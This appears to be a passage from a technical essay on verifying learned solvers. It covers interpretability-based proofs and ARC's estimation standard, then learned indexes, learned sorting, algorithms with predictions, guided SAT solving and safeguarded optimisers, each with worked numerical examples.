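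$$X = \begin{pmatrix} A & C \\ B & D \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network receives $A$, $B$ and $C$, and has to fill in $D$. Without added noise, $D$ has only one possible value, because $A$ has the same rank as the whole matrix. The bottom rows are therefore combinations of the top rows. If $W$ contains the weights of these combinations, then $B = WA$ and $D = WC$. In the table with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(2, ?)$, for example, $W$ is 2 and the missing entry is $2 \cdot 2 = 4$.

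Lutz and colleagues kept only the attention heads and removed the step that makes their weights positive and sum to 1. Each layer then does nothing except multiply and add matrices. They extracted the rule in several steps:

1. They reduced the number of heads in each layer from eight to one, which had little effect on the error.
2. They multiplied the remaining head's weight matrices together, which left two 20-by-20 matrices per layer. Nearly all the large entries were on the diagonals.
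3. They set the small entries to zero and replaced the others with a few shared values. The 800 entries in each layer were now described by just three numbers.
4. They compared these numbers across layers and found that they followed a fixed pattern, so that one rule could describe every layer.

Write $\|A\|$ for the largest singular value of $A$, and let $\rho = 1/\|A\|^2$. In the form that Lutz and colleagues analyse, each layer replaces the four blocks as follows, starting from $D = 0$:

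$$\begin{aligned} A &\leftarrow A - \eta\rho\, A A^T A, & \qquad C &\leftarrow C - \gamma\rho\, A A^T C,\\ B &\leftarrow B - \eta\rho\, B A^T A, & \qquad D &\leftarrow D + \gamma\rho\, B A^T C. \end{aligned}$$

They call this rule EAGLE. The numbers $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are step sizes, and every right-hand side uses the old values of the blocks.

The two lines on the right move the answer from $C$ to $D$. Since $B = WA$, the amount added to $D$ is $\gamma\rho\, W A A^T C$, which is $W$ times the amount subtracted from $C$. The sum $D + WC$ therefore never changes. $D$ starts at zero, so the sum starts as $WC$, the correct answer. If later steps shrink $C$ to zero, $D$ will equal that answer. Until then, the error in $D$ is $W$ times what is left of $C$.

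The two lines on the left make $C$ shrink faster. They multiply $A$ and $B$ by the same matrix, so $B = WA$ remains true, but they reduce the large singular values of $A$ by a greater proportion than the small ones, which brings the singular values closer together. Suppose $A$ has singular values 1 and 0.1, with $\eta = \tfrac13$ and $\gamma = 1$. If $A$ stayed the same, the part of $C$ that belongs to the small singular value would shrink by 1% per step and take about 460 steps to fall below 1% of its original size. With the updates, the ratio of the small singular value to the large one rises from 0.1 to 0.15, then 0.22, and reaches 0.97 after seven steps. The same part of $C$ then falls below 1% of its original size after eight steps.

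This makes it possible to prove how fast the rule converges. Lutz and colleagues show that with $\eta = \tfrac13$ and $\gamma = 1$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps that grows like

$$\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $A$, and the second term also depends slightly on the sizes of $W$ and $C$. The first term counts the steps that bring the singular values close together. After that, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. The updates to $A$ closely resemble the Newton–Schulz iteration, a method from 1933 for inverting matrices.

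### The rule and the network

The theorem covers the rule, which the network only approximates. When Lutz and colleagues compared the two layer by layer, the mean squared difference per entry was at most about 0.0005, averaged over ten training runs. Using one fixed ratio between the step sizes added a squared error of about 0.00035 to the predictions, compared with about 0.001 for the trained network itself. The rule therefore describes the network's typical behaviour well, but these figures are averages over random matrices and don't bound the difference on any particular matrix.

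The theorem's settings also differ from the network's. The theorem allows as many steps as the accuracy requires, whereas the network has a fixed number of layers. The network's step sizes are about 1 and 1.9, while the theorem's are $\tfrac13$ and 1. The theorem's $\rho$ depends on the actual matrix $A$, but the network's weights are fixed, so it must use the same scale for every input. During training, the network learned a scale that matches the largest matrices in a typical batch.

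From the rule we can work out when a fixed scale causes trouble. Let $T$ be the value that the network uses in place of $\|A\|$ in its first layer. The part of $C$ that belongs to a singular value $s$ is multiplied by

$$1 - 1.9\,(s/T)^2.$$

If $s$ is more than about 2.6% above $T$, this factor is below $-1$, so that part of $C$ grows instead of shrinking. At $s = 2T$ it becomes 6.6 times as large, and the error in the answer grows with it. Lutz and colleagues saw occasional spikes in the training error, which they attribute to matrices with an unusually large $\|A\|$. A user could therefore calculate $\|A\|$ first and reject any matrix whose norm is too large. An average error rate would not have shown where the network fails.

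A theorem about the network would have to cover its actual weights, including the small entries that the extraction set to zero, and bound the combined effect of those entries for every matrix in some region. But a programmer can use the result without the network or a theorem about it, by writing EAGLE as ordinary code, calculating $\rho$ correctly and running the rule for as long as necessary. The theorem about EAGLE then applies to the code, apart from rounding errors.

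When one computer holds all the data, this rule does not beat the best textbook method, because standard least-squares solvers already compute the answer directly. At a condition number of 10,000, EAGLE needed about a hundredth as many iterations as the iterative conjugate gradient method, but each iteration takes much more computation. The rule is more useful when the data are spread over several machines that can exchange only small messages. Lutz and colleagues trained a second version of the network in which each head could read the data from only one machine. Training put no limit on the messages between machines, but the network learned to send only the updates to $C$ and $D$. The extracted rule was the same, except that the machines averaged these two blocks after each step. It needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many rounds of communication as gradient descent. A third version,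 with smaller weight matrices, applied the rule to a random projection of the data.

The extraction depended heavily on the design of the experiment. Each layer only multiplies and adds matrices, so we can write its effect as an exact formula. The hidden block is always in the same corner, and the visible blocks determine it. Gopalani and colleagues' network has none of these advantages. It reads numbers as words, contains other nonlinear layers besides attention, and must handle any pattern of hidden entries, including some that leave the answer undetermined. The two experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference matters most. Nobody has extracted the algorithm from Gopalani and colleagues' network, which is the one of the two that beats a textbook method on its own training distribution.

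### Understanding that shortens a proof

Lutz and colleagues measured how well their rule fits, but a small average difference doesn't show how much an explanation guarantees. One way to measure this is to use the explanation in a proof about the network. If a network has a finite set of possible inputs, running it on all of them proves its accuracy. An explanation is useful if it allows a much shorter proof.

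Suppose a small transformer has to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. There are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Inspection of the weights suggests that its one attention head gives most weight to the largest number, and that the rest of the network copies whatever number the head selects. To turn this into a proof, we need two facts about the weights:

- The head gives each number $t$ a score of exactly $t$, and its attention weights are proportional to $e^t$.
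- When the head selects a number, the network's output favours that number over every other answer by at least 10 points. No number that it selects favours one answer over another by more than 20 points.

Take a list in which every number is either equal to the largest or at least 2 below it. Each smaller number then has at most $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ times the weight of the largest. Even with three smaller numbers, the largest gets at least $1/(1 + 3 \times 0.135) \approx 0.71$ of the total. In the worst case the other three all favour the same wrong answer, and the correct answer still leads by

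$$0.71 \times 10 - 0.29 \times 20 \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

The network is therefore right on every list that has no number exactly 1 below the largest, and these make up 93.9% of all lists. The proof requires checking only the 64 scores and a table of 4,096 output values, instead of 16.8 million lists. It doesn't cover the remaining lists, although the network may well get those right too. A longer proof that treated some of them separately would give a higher bound on the network's accuracy.

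If the scores can differ from $t$ by up to 0.5 for reasons nobody understands, two numbers that differ by 2 may have scores that differ by only 1, and the argument fails for them. It still works if every smaller number is at least 3 below the largest, which covers 88.1% of the lists. The unexplained errors would lower the proven accuracy by almost six percentage points, even if they never caused a wrong answer.

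Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of several numbers and compared 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of these errors, even though most probably cancel out in practice. In a deeper network, the worst case for one layer becomes the starting point for the next, so the bound can soon become useless.

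### A standard for a complete explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats an explanation of a trained network as a deduction from the weights that estimates how well the network performs. The deduction doesn't have to be a proof, so it can assume that unexplained errors are random and mostly cancel. Because that assumption may be wrong, the estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

ARC evaluates these estimates in two ways. The practical test is whether an estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The stricter test, called surprise accounting, measures in bits how much of the network's performance an explanation leaves to coincidence. If the explanation relies on a fact about the weights that had a one-in-two chance of being true, that fact adds one bit to the total, and a one-in-1,024 coincidence adds ten. Any difference between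 the estimate and the actual performance adds further bits. ARC considers an explanation complete if the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. An explanation that checks a long list of cases will usually fail this test, because each successful check adds to the total.

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest report the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a few stored values, called neurons, after each number.

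The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it has to report the position of the smaller one. It is easiest to understand through a version that ARC built by hand. Two neurons $p$ and $q$ start at zero, and after each new number $x$ they become

$$p \leftarrow \max(0,\; q - p + x), \qquad q \leftarrow \max(0,\; p - q - x).$$

For the list 3, 5, the neurons are $(3, 0)$ after the first number and $(2, 0)$ after the second. In general, $p$ ends up as the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and $q$ as the amount by which the first exceeds the second, so at least one of them is zero. The network outputs "first" if $p$ is larger and "second" if $q$ is larger, and this version is always right.

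The trained network has slightly different weights. Its decision depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the two numbers. The coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ are always positive, but their values depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four of these regions, the two numbers are never close enough for the difference between the coefficients to matter. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about one part in $2^{11}$. The network therefore errs only if the two numbers are almost equal. When they come from a standard normal distribution, it errs about once in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$ cases, or once in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating this rate from random samples would take tens of thousands of runs.

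The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 to check the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 to compare the coefficients in the first four regions, and 11 for each of the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about this much optimisation, so it regards the network as fully understood.

The next network has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately would now take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, but is less sure that the explanation meets the stricter test.

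With 432 parameters, 16 neurons and lists of ten numbers, the method breaks down. This network is right 95.3% of the time, and ARC has worked out what some of its neurons do. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far. After each new number $x$, they become approximately

$$u \leftarrow u + v, \qquad v \leftarrow \max(0,\; x - u - v).$$

On the list 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from $(0, 3)$ to $(3, 0)$ to $(3, 2)$, and the sum is always the largest number read so far. Three other neurons use this pair. One compares the latest number with the maximum so far, and the other two leave out one of the earlier numbers when they take the maximum, which is useful because the maximum without the largest number is the second largest.

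Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC has not found a simple role for them. The formulas for the first five are approximate, and the errors matter more for the neurons that depend on several others. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that uses the same idea for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handmade one. The handmade network therefore doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time.

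ARC challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. This is fairly demanding for such a small network, because sampling about 450 random lists is enough to estimate its 95.3% accuracy to within roughly one percentage point. To keep a method from succeeding by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered versions.

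Nobody appears to have met the challenge yet. Others have described more of the network's behaviour, including which neurons are active after the largest number arrives, but they observed these patterns rather than deducing an estimate from the weights. ARC's later progress has been on networks with random weights. AIcrowd, which ran ARC's prize contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

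*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC would use an estimator that receives advice from the training process. The estimator would calculate the probability of a rare failure, and developers would then train the network to reduce that probability.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's executive director, separates two assumptions behind this plan. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. The director considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all the surprising results of their computational experiments. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network. If training can discover a complicated procedure automatically, a similar search might discover its explanation. The director puts the chance that this second assumption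 holds below one half, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI is broadly superhuman.

AlgZoo is evidence against the second assumption, at least for present methods, because training produced the 432-parameter network and researchers have not adequately explained it despite substantial work. But they analyzed it mostly by hand, and ARC is looking for an automatic method.

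An explanation that meets ARC's standard might also be unreadable to people. *Competing with sampling* contrasts the usual goal of partial understanding by humans with ARC's goal of full understanding by an algorithm. The explanation could be a huge file that only the estimator uses. We could then know how often a network fails without being able to describe what it does.

### Finding faults with a partial explanation

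Some researchers consider complete explanations the wrong goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks practical problems it is well placed to solve and runs experiments to test whether its methods help.

Even the small networks described above support part of this argument. After the sudden drop in error, the position vectors in Gopalani and colleagues' network form clusters for entries in the same column, so the network has learned where the columns of a 7-column table are. It does badly on tables with a different number of columns, while extra or missing rows matter much less. We can connect these facts without knowing the whole algorithm. ARC's incomplete analyses also led to hand-built networks that are more accurate than the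 trained ones (99.99% versus 98.5% for lists of three numbers).

Finding a fault is easier than ruling one out, because a suspected fault suggests an input to try. If the network fails on that input, the fault is real, even if the explanation behind the suspicion was incomplete or partly wrong. To conclude that no fault exists, we have to account for everything the explanation leaves out. For example, Gopalani and colleagues found five heads in the third and fourth layers that didn't fit their main categories. Giving these heads equal weights raised the error on hidden entries only from 0.0143 to 0.0158, so they hardly matter on average. But they could matter a great deal on some rare type of table, which an average over 256 random tables would probably not reveal.

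Large networks may also be easier to understand partially than these examples suggest. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata attributes much of the evidence for this to weak tools and to flaws in the design of an early image model. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% were.

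Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, people will be able to find many more faults by inspection. But knowing what each neuron responds to is like knowing which entries each attention head uses. The matrix-completion network has only 32 heads, most with a recognisable role, and we still can't write down how it calculates a missing entry. A user who needs a guarantee for a solver like this has to get it from something other than an explanation of how the network works.

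## Combining an unverified model with a method that guarantees the result

Engineers can put a model inside an ordinary algorithm that returns the right answer whatever the model suggests. The model's mistakes can then only slow the algorithm down, so it doesn't matter much that nobody understands the model. It only has to be right often enough to save more time than it uses.

### Learned indexes

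A database keeps records sorted by a key, such as a timestamp, and uses an index to find a given key quickly. The usual index is a B-tree, which narrows the position by comparing the key with a few stored ones at each level. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) replaced the B-tree with a model that predicts the position directly.

The predictions are slightly wrong, but the list of stored keys is finite, so the program that builds the index can run the model on every key and record the largest error in each direction. Suppose there are 200 million keys and no prediction is off by more than 100 places. To look up a key, the database computes the predicted position and runs a binary search on the 201 positions around it. This search always finds the key if it is stored, and it takes about 8 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to search the whole list.

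With a single model, one badly predicted key would widen the search for all the others. Kraska and colleagues therefore used a top model that picks one of thousands of small models, each with its own error limits. If a small model's error exceeds a threshold, a B-tree can replace it. On data that no model can learn, the whole index would become a B-tree, so its worst-case speed is roughly that of a B-tree.

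The recorded limits cover only the stored keys. To return all records from noon onward, the program must find the first key at or after noon, and noon itself may not be in the list. If the model sometimes predicts an earlier position for a larger key, the correct position may lie outside the search window. In a sorted list, a search that misses in this way always ends at the edge of its window, so the program can widen the window and continue. New records also invalidate the limits. *Are Updatable Learned Indexes Ready?* (2022) describes indexes that use finer models where the error has passed a threshold.

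On three sets of about 200 million numbers, the best learned indexes were 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast as the best B-tree and used less than a quarter of the memory. The gain was largest for map longitudes, at 82 nanoseconds against 265. On text keys it shrank to about 8%, and some learned versions were slower than the B-tree. Speed also depends heavily on the implementation. A first attempt with standard machine-learning software took 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction. *Evaluating Learned Spatial Indexes* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons are still limited and that performance varies, so developers have to measure the speed on their own data. If the learned index is too slow, they have a reason to keep the B-tree but no reason to doubt the learned index's answers.

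### Learned sorting

AlphaDev's learned system wrote fixed sorting routines, whereas LearnedSort trains a small model on a 1% sample of each list it sorts. The model estimates what fraction of the list's items are smaller than a given item, which gives that item's approximate position in the sorted list. Ordinary code then moves the items into buckets according to these predictions, orders each bucket with the model's help, and finishes with insertion sort (Kristo, Vaidya and Kraska, 2021, *Defeating duplicates*). Insertion sort takes each item in turn and moves it left past every larger one.

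Suppose the model has learned that the items are spread evenly between 0 and 100. It then assigns an item $x$ to slot $\lfloor x/10 \rfloor$:

| Item | 62 | 8 | 95 | 35 | 47 | 12 | 68 | 31 | 55 | 83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted slot | 6 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Reading out the slots in order gives 8, 12, 35, 31, 47, 55, 62, 68, 83, 95. Only 35 and 31 are out of order. Insertion sort fixes this with ten comparisons, while sorting ten items by comparisons alone takes at least 22 in the worst case.

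If the model had arranged the items in reverse order, insertion sort would still return the right list, but it would need 45 comparisons. For a million items, it would need about 500 billion, compared with about 20 million for mergesort. The model can't make the output wrong, but this simplified version could take 25,000 times as long as mergesort. *Sorting with Predictions* (Bai and Coester, 2023) states that the theoretical bound on LearnedSort's running time grows like $n^2$, though it is much faster in practice. A method in *Theoretical Analysis of Learned Database Operations under Distribution Shift through Distribution Learnability* (2024) avoids this slowdown by measuring the model's error first and switching to mergesort if the error is too large.

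Kristo and colleagues report that the original LearnedSort was on average 30% faster than the next-best method (a single-threaded relative of IPS4o), 49% faster than radix sort and 238% faster than the C++ standard library's sort. Repeated items slowed it down, because equal items get equal predictions and overfill their buckets. When 72% of the items were duplicates, its speed fell by 22%. Version 2.0 removed this weakness and was 4.8 times as fast as the original on lists with many duplicates.

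LearnedSort's developers made these measurements themselves. They also disputed a benchmark by the developers of IPS4o, saying that it had run into a known bug in LearnedSort and used no real data. *Towards Parallel Learned Sorting* (2022) calls LearnedSort 2.0 competitive with IPS4o but notes that IPS4o can still be faster because it can use all of a machine's processor cores and LearnedSort can't. *LearnedSort as a learning-augmented SampleSort* (Carvalho and Lawrence, 2023) combines the two programs and reports better parallel performance than IPS4o alone.

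### Consistency and robustness

The theory of algorithms with predictions measures the possible gains and losses with the competitive ratio. For a quantity we want to minimize, this is the algorithm's value divided by the lowest value possible with the whole input known in advance. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) calls an algorithm $\alpha$-consistent if this ratio approaches $\alpha$ as the prediction error goes to zero, and $\beta$-robust if the ratio never exceeds $\beta$, however bad the predictions are.

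The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how long the season will last. In the worst case, renting for 99 days and buying on day 100 costs 199, just under twice the 100 that buying at the start would have cost. For large purchase prices, no fixed rule without predictions can guarantee a much lower ratio. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that uses a forecast of the season's length. The skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is at least 100 days, and otherwise waits until day 200.

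When a forecast of a long season is right, the skier pays 149 instead of 100. If the forecast is long but the season ends on day 50, the skier pays 149 instead of 50. If the forecast is short but the season lasts 200 days, the skier pays 299 instead of 100. The rule is therefore 1.5-consistent and 3-robust. Buying even earlier after a long forecast and even later after a short one would improve consistency but worsen robustness. For large purchase prices, no fixed rule can improve on both. The skier has to decide how much to trust the forecast before knowing whether it is right.

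Sorting allows a better bargain. Bai and Coester assume that each item $i$ comes with a predicted position that is off by $\eta_i$ places. Their algorithm sorts the list with a number of comparisons that grows like

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2(\eta_i + 2).$$

With perfect predictions, this sum is $n$. Since no position can be off by more than $n$ places, the sum never grows faster than $n \log n$, which is mergesort's growth rate. If a million items are each off by six places, every term is 3, compared with about 20 when the predictions are useless. The formula leaves out a constant factor. Bai and Coester also proved that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on the errors.

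The logarithm arises because the program doubles its distance from the guess as it searches. It looks 1, 2, 4, then 8 places away, and so on, until it passes the right position, then runs a binary search between the last two places it checked. An error of 1,000 places therefore adds only about 20 comparisons. Unlike LearnedSort, the algorithm works for items that aren't numbers, if something supplies the predicted positions.

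### Guidance inside a complete SAT solver

NeuroSAT and QuerySAT output an assignment and do worse than local search. Tönshoff and Grohe (2025), in *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, used a similar network to guide a complete solver instead. The network reads the formula once and gives every variable a weight and a preferred value. When the solver decides where to branch, it multiplies its own score for each variable by the weight, and it tries the preferred value first. The rest of the solver, including the steps that derive forced values and new clauses, is unchanged, so it remains sound and complete. A conflict-driven solver can still write a proof that a formula is unsatisfiable.

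For training, they ran the solver on each formula with 40 different random choices of weights and preferred values, and adjusted the network towards the choices that needed the fewest branching decisions. The training formulas were small enough to solve in a fraction of a second. These are mean times in seconds on larger ones, including the network's own running time of about 0.1 seconds:

| Formulas | Glucose | Glucose with network | March | March with network |
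|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables, satisfiable | 598 | 187 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Random 3-SAT, 400 variables, unsatisfiable | 1,896 | 1,113 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Three-colouring, 600 nodes, unsatisfiable | 194 | 155 | 314 | 197 |
| Breaking a cipher, unsatisfiable | 162 | 65 | 467 | 169 |

The network cut Glucose's time on satisfiable random formulas by 69%, but this is the least useful result in the table, because March without a network is about 26 times as fast as the guided Glucose. On unsatisfiable random formulas, where March is already very strong, guidance didn't help it. The cipher formulas are better evidence because Glucose was already the faster solver there, and the network made it 2.5 times as fast. Training took one to two days on a machine with a modern graphics processor. At 97 seconds saved per formula, the total time saved exceeds the training time after roughly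 900 to 1,800 formulas of this kind.

This design also makes the limits of graph networks much less serious. A network that can't distinguish two variables gives both the same weight, but the solver still tries different values for them.

Bad weights can't cause a wrong answer, but nothing limits how much they can slow the solver down, so the guided solver is not robust in the technical sense. *On Dynamic Graph Algorithms with Predictions* (2023) describes a general remedy, which is to alternate between steps of the guided and unguided algorithms and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two. But if a formula takes 162 seconds without guidance and 65 with it, alternating takes 130, which loses two thirds of the time that guidance saved.

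### Learned optimisers with safeguards

Optimisation programs look for the lowest value of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. In the nonlinear conjugate gradient method, the direction of step $k$ is

$$d_k = -g_k + \beta_k d_{k-1},$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and $\beta_k$ determines how much of the previous direction to keep. There are several textbook formulas for $\beta_k$, and all of them sometimes break down. In *Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods*, Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki (2026) let a small network propose $\beta_k$ when the formula fails or progress stalls. A second network can propose a longer first step after the usual search for a step length has failed.

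Before using any direction, the program checks that

$$g_k^T d_k \le -\delta\|g_k\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \|d_k\| \le \kappa\|g_k\|.$$

The first condition requires the direction to lead downhill, and the second limits its length. If a proposal fails either condition, the program moves $\beta_k$ to the nearest value that passes both. Such a value always exists because $\beta_k = 0$, which gives steepest descent, always passes. The program then accepts a step only if the function decreases enough.

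These tests ensure that every step lowers the function by at least $\mu\|g_k\|^2$ for some fixed $\mu > 0$, provided the gradient doesn't change too abruptly. If the function can't fall below some value, the sum of the $\|g_k\|^2$ is finite, so the gradient must shrink to zero. The proof doesn't depend on how $\beta_k$ was produced, so it holds for any network. But it only shows that the method approaches a flat point, which may not be the lowest point. It also gives only a weak guarantee of speed, because $\mu$ shrinks like $1/\kappa^2$ and the experiments used $\kappa = 100{,}000$.

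Kimiaei and Babaie-Kafaki added the networks and safeguards to six textbook methods and tested them on 480 problems. Each new version solved between 9 and 30 more problems than the original. The largest gain was from 384 to 414, where the new version solved 31 problems that the original did not and failed on one that the original solved. On problems that both versions solved, they usually used the same number of function evaluations, but the new version usually took longer to run.

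The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from learning, because the new versions also had better rules for recovering from failures. In a separate test, a recovery rule alone, with no network, cut the number of evaluations from 1,491 to 543. The convergence proof also doesn't cover the released method's optional emergency step for when everything else fails.

*Learning to optimize with guarantees* (2025) notes that safeguards like these may be too conservative, and that building on textbook updates limits what a network can learn. Häusner, Rudzusika and colleagues (2026) used no such safeguards in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling*. One of their tests was matrix completion with some of the visible entries corrupted. For the eight steps it was trained on, their method got closer to the minimum than every classical method with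 the same number of steps. It stopped improving after about 14 steps, and two classical methods overtook it, one at step 20 and the other at step 29. Their theorem bounds the distance from the minimum, but the bound depends on the networks' errors and was vacuous when the researchers calculated it.

A user could run the eight learned steps and then switch to a classical method. The problem is convex, so the classical method reaches the minimum from any starting point, and a bad start only makes it slower. This guarantees the minimum of the chosen objective, but that minimum may not be the hidden matrix.

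### The cost of checking and falling back

When a reliable checker exists, a program can run the model, check its answer, and run the textbook solver only if the check fails. Let $t_m$, $t_c$ and $t_s$ be the times for the model, the check and the solver, and let $p$ be the fraction of answers that the checker rejects. The mean time per instance is

$$t_m + t_c + p\,t_s.$$

If the model takes 1 millisecond, the check 0.1 and the solver 100, and the check rejects 1% of the model's answers, the mean time is $1 + 0.1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 2.1$ milliseconds, about 48 times as fast as the solver alone. Nearly half of that time is spent running the solver on the rejected 1%, so making the model twice as fast would only reduce the mean to 1.6 milliseconds.

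The rejection rate can be much higher than the error rate. For example, Amit and colleagues' verifier rejected 39.7% of one network's answers, and most of the rejected answers were correct. At that rate, the mean time in this example would be 40.8 milliseconds.

The formula also assumes that the solver takes as long on rejected instances as on others. Suppose the solver averages 100 milliseconds because it takes 5,000 milliseconds on the hardest 1% of instances and about 50 on the rest. If the model fails on exactly that 1%, the mean time with fallback is $1.1 + 0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 51.1$ milliseconds. The speed-up is then only about twofold, although the model is right as often as before.

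An adversary can remove the gain altogether by sending instances on which the model fails. If every answer fails the check, each instance takes 101.1 milliseconds, 1.1% longer than with the solver alone. This worst case is excellent as a competitive ratio, but it is much worse for a company that bought its computers expecting 2.1 milliseconds, because a machine that could handle 476 requests a second can now handle fewer than ten. Even if only 5% of the requests come from the adversary, the mean rises to about 7 milliseconds. The answers all remain correct, but most users may not get theirs in time. To prevent this, the company has to pay for enough computers to run the solver on every request, or limit how often any one user can trigger it.

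### When there is nothing to fall back on

Indexing and sorting are favourable cases because the textbook method always succeeds, and the model only makes it faster. But people often want a learned solver because it can solve instances the textbook method can't. A check is still useful for these instances, but if it detects an error, the user is left without an answer. For example, a network might propose an assignment for a formula that no complete solver can settle in a reasonable time. If the assignment violates a clause, the user has no solution and doesn't know whether one exists.

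Suppose a network solves 990 of 1,000 instances and the textbook method solves 600. If the two fail independently, the textbook method solves about six of the ten instances the network misses. If the network fails only on the hardest instances, the textbook method may solve none of them. The user could also run the network again with different random choices, but this helps only if the network doesn't keep making the same mistake.

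In matrix completion, if a completed 7-by-7 table is far from rank 2, the user can run nuclear-norm minimisation instead. This method always returns something, but it is the less accurate one on such tables and has no guarantee at this size. Forecasting centres that run learned and physics-based models side by side also have a second answer, but they have no way to determine in time which forecast to drop.

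Some users can accept having no answer, as when a mathematician leaves a formula unsolved, but a grid operator has to choose some setting for the power stations. The operator therefore needs a default setting that is known to be safe, even if expensive, and has to work it out before the network fails.
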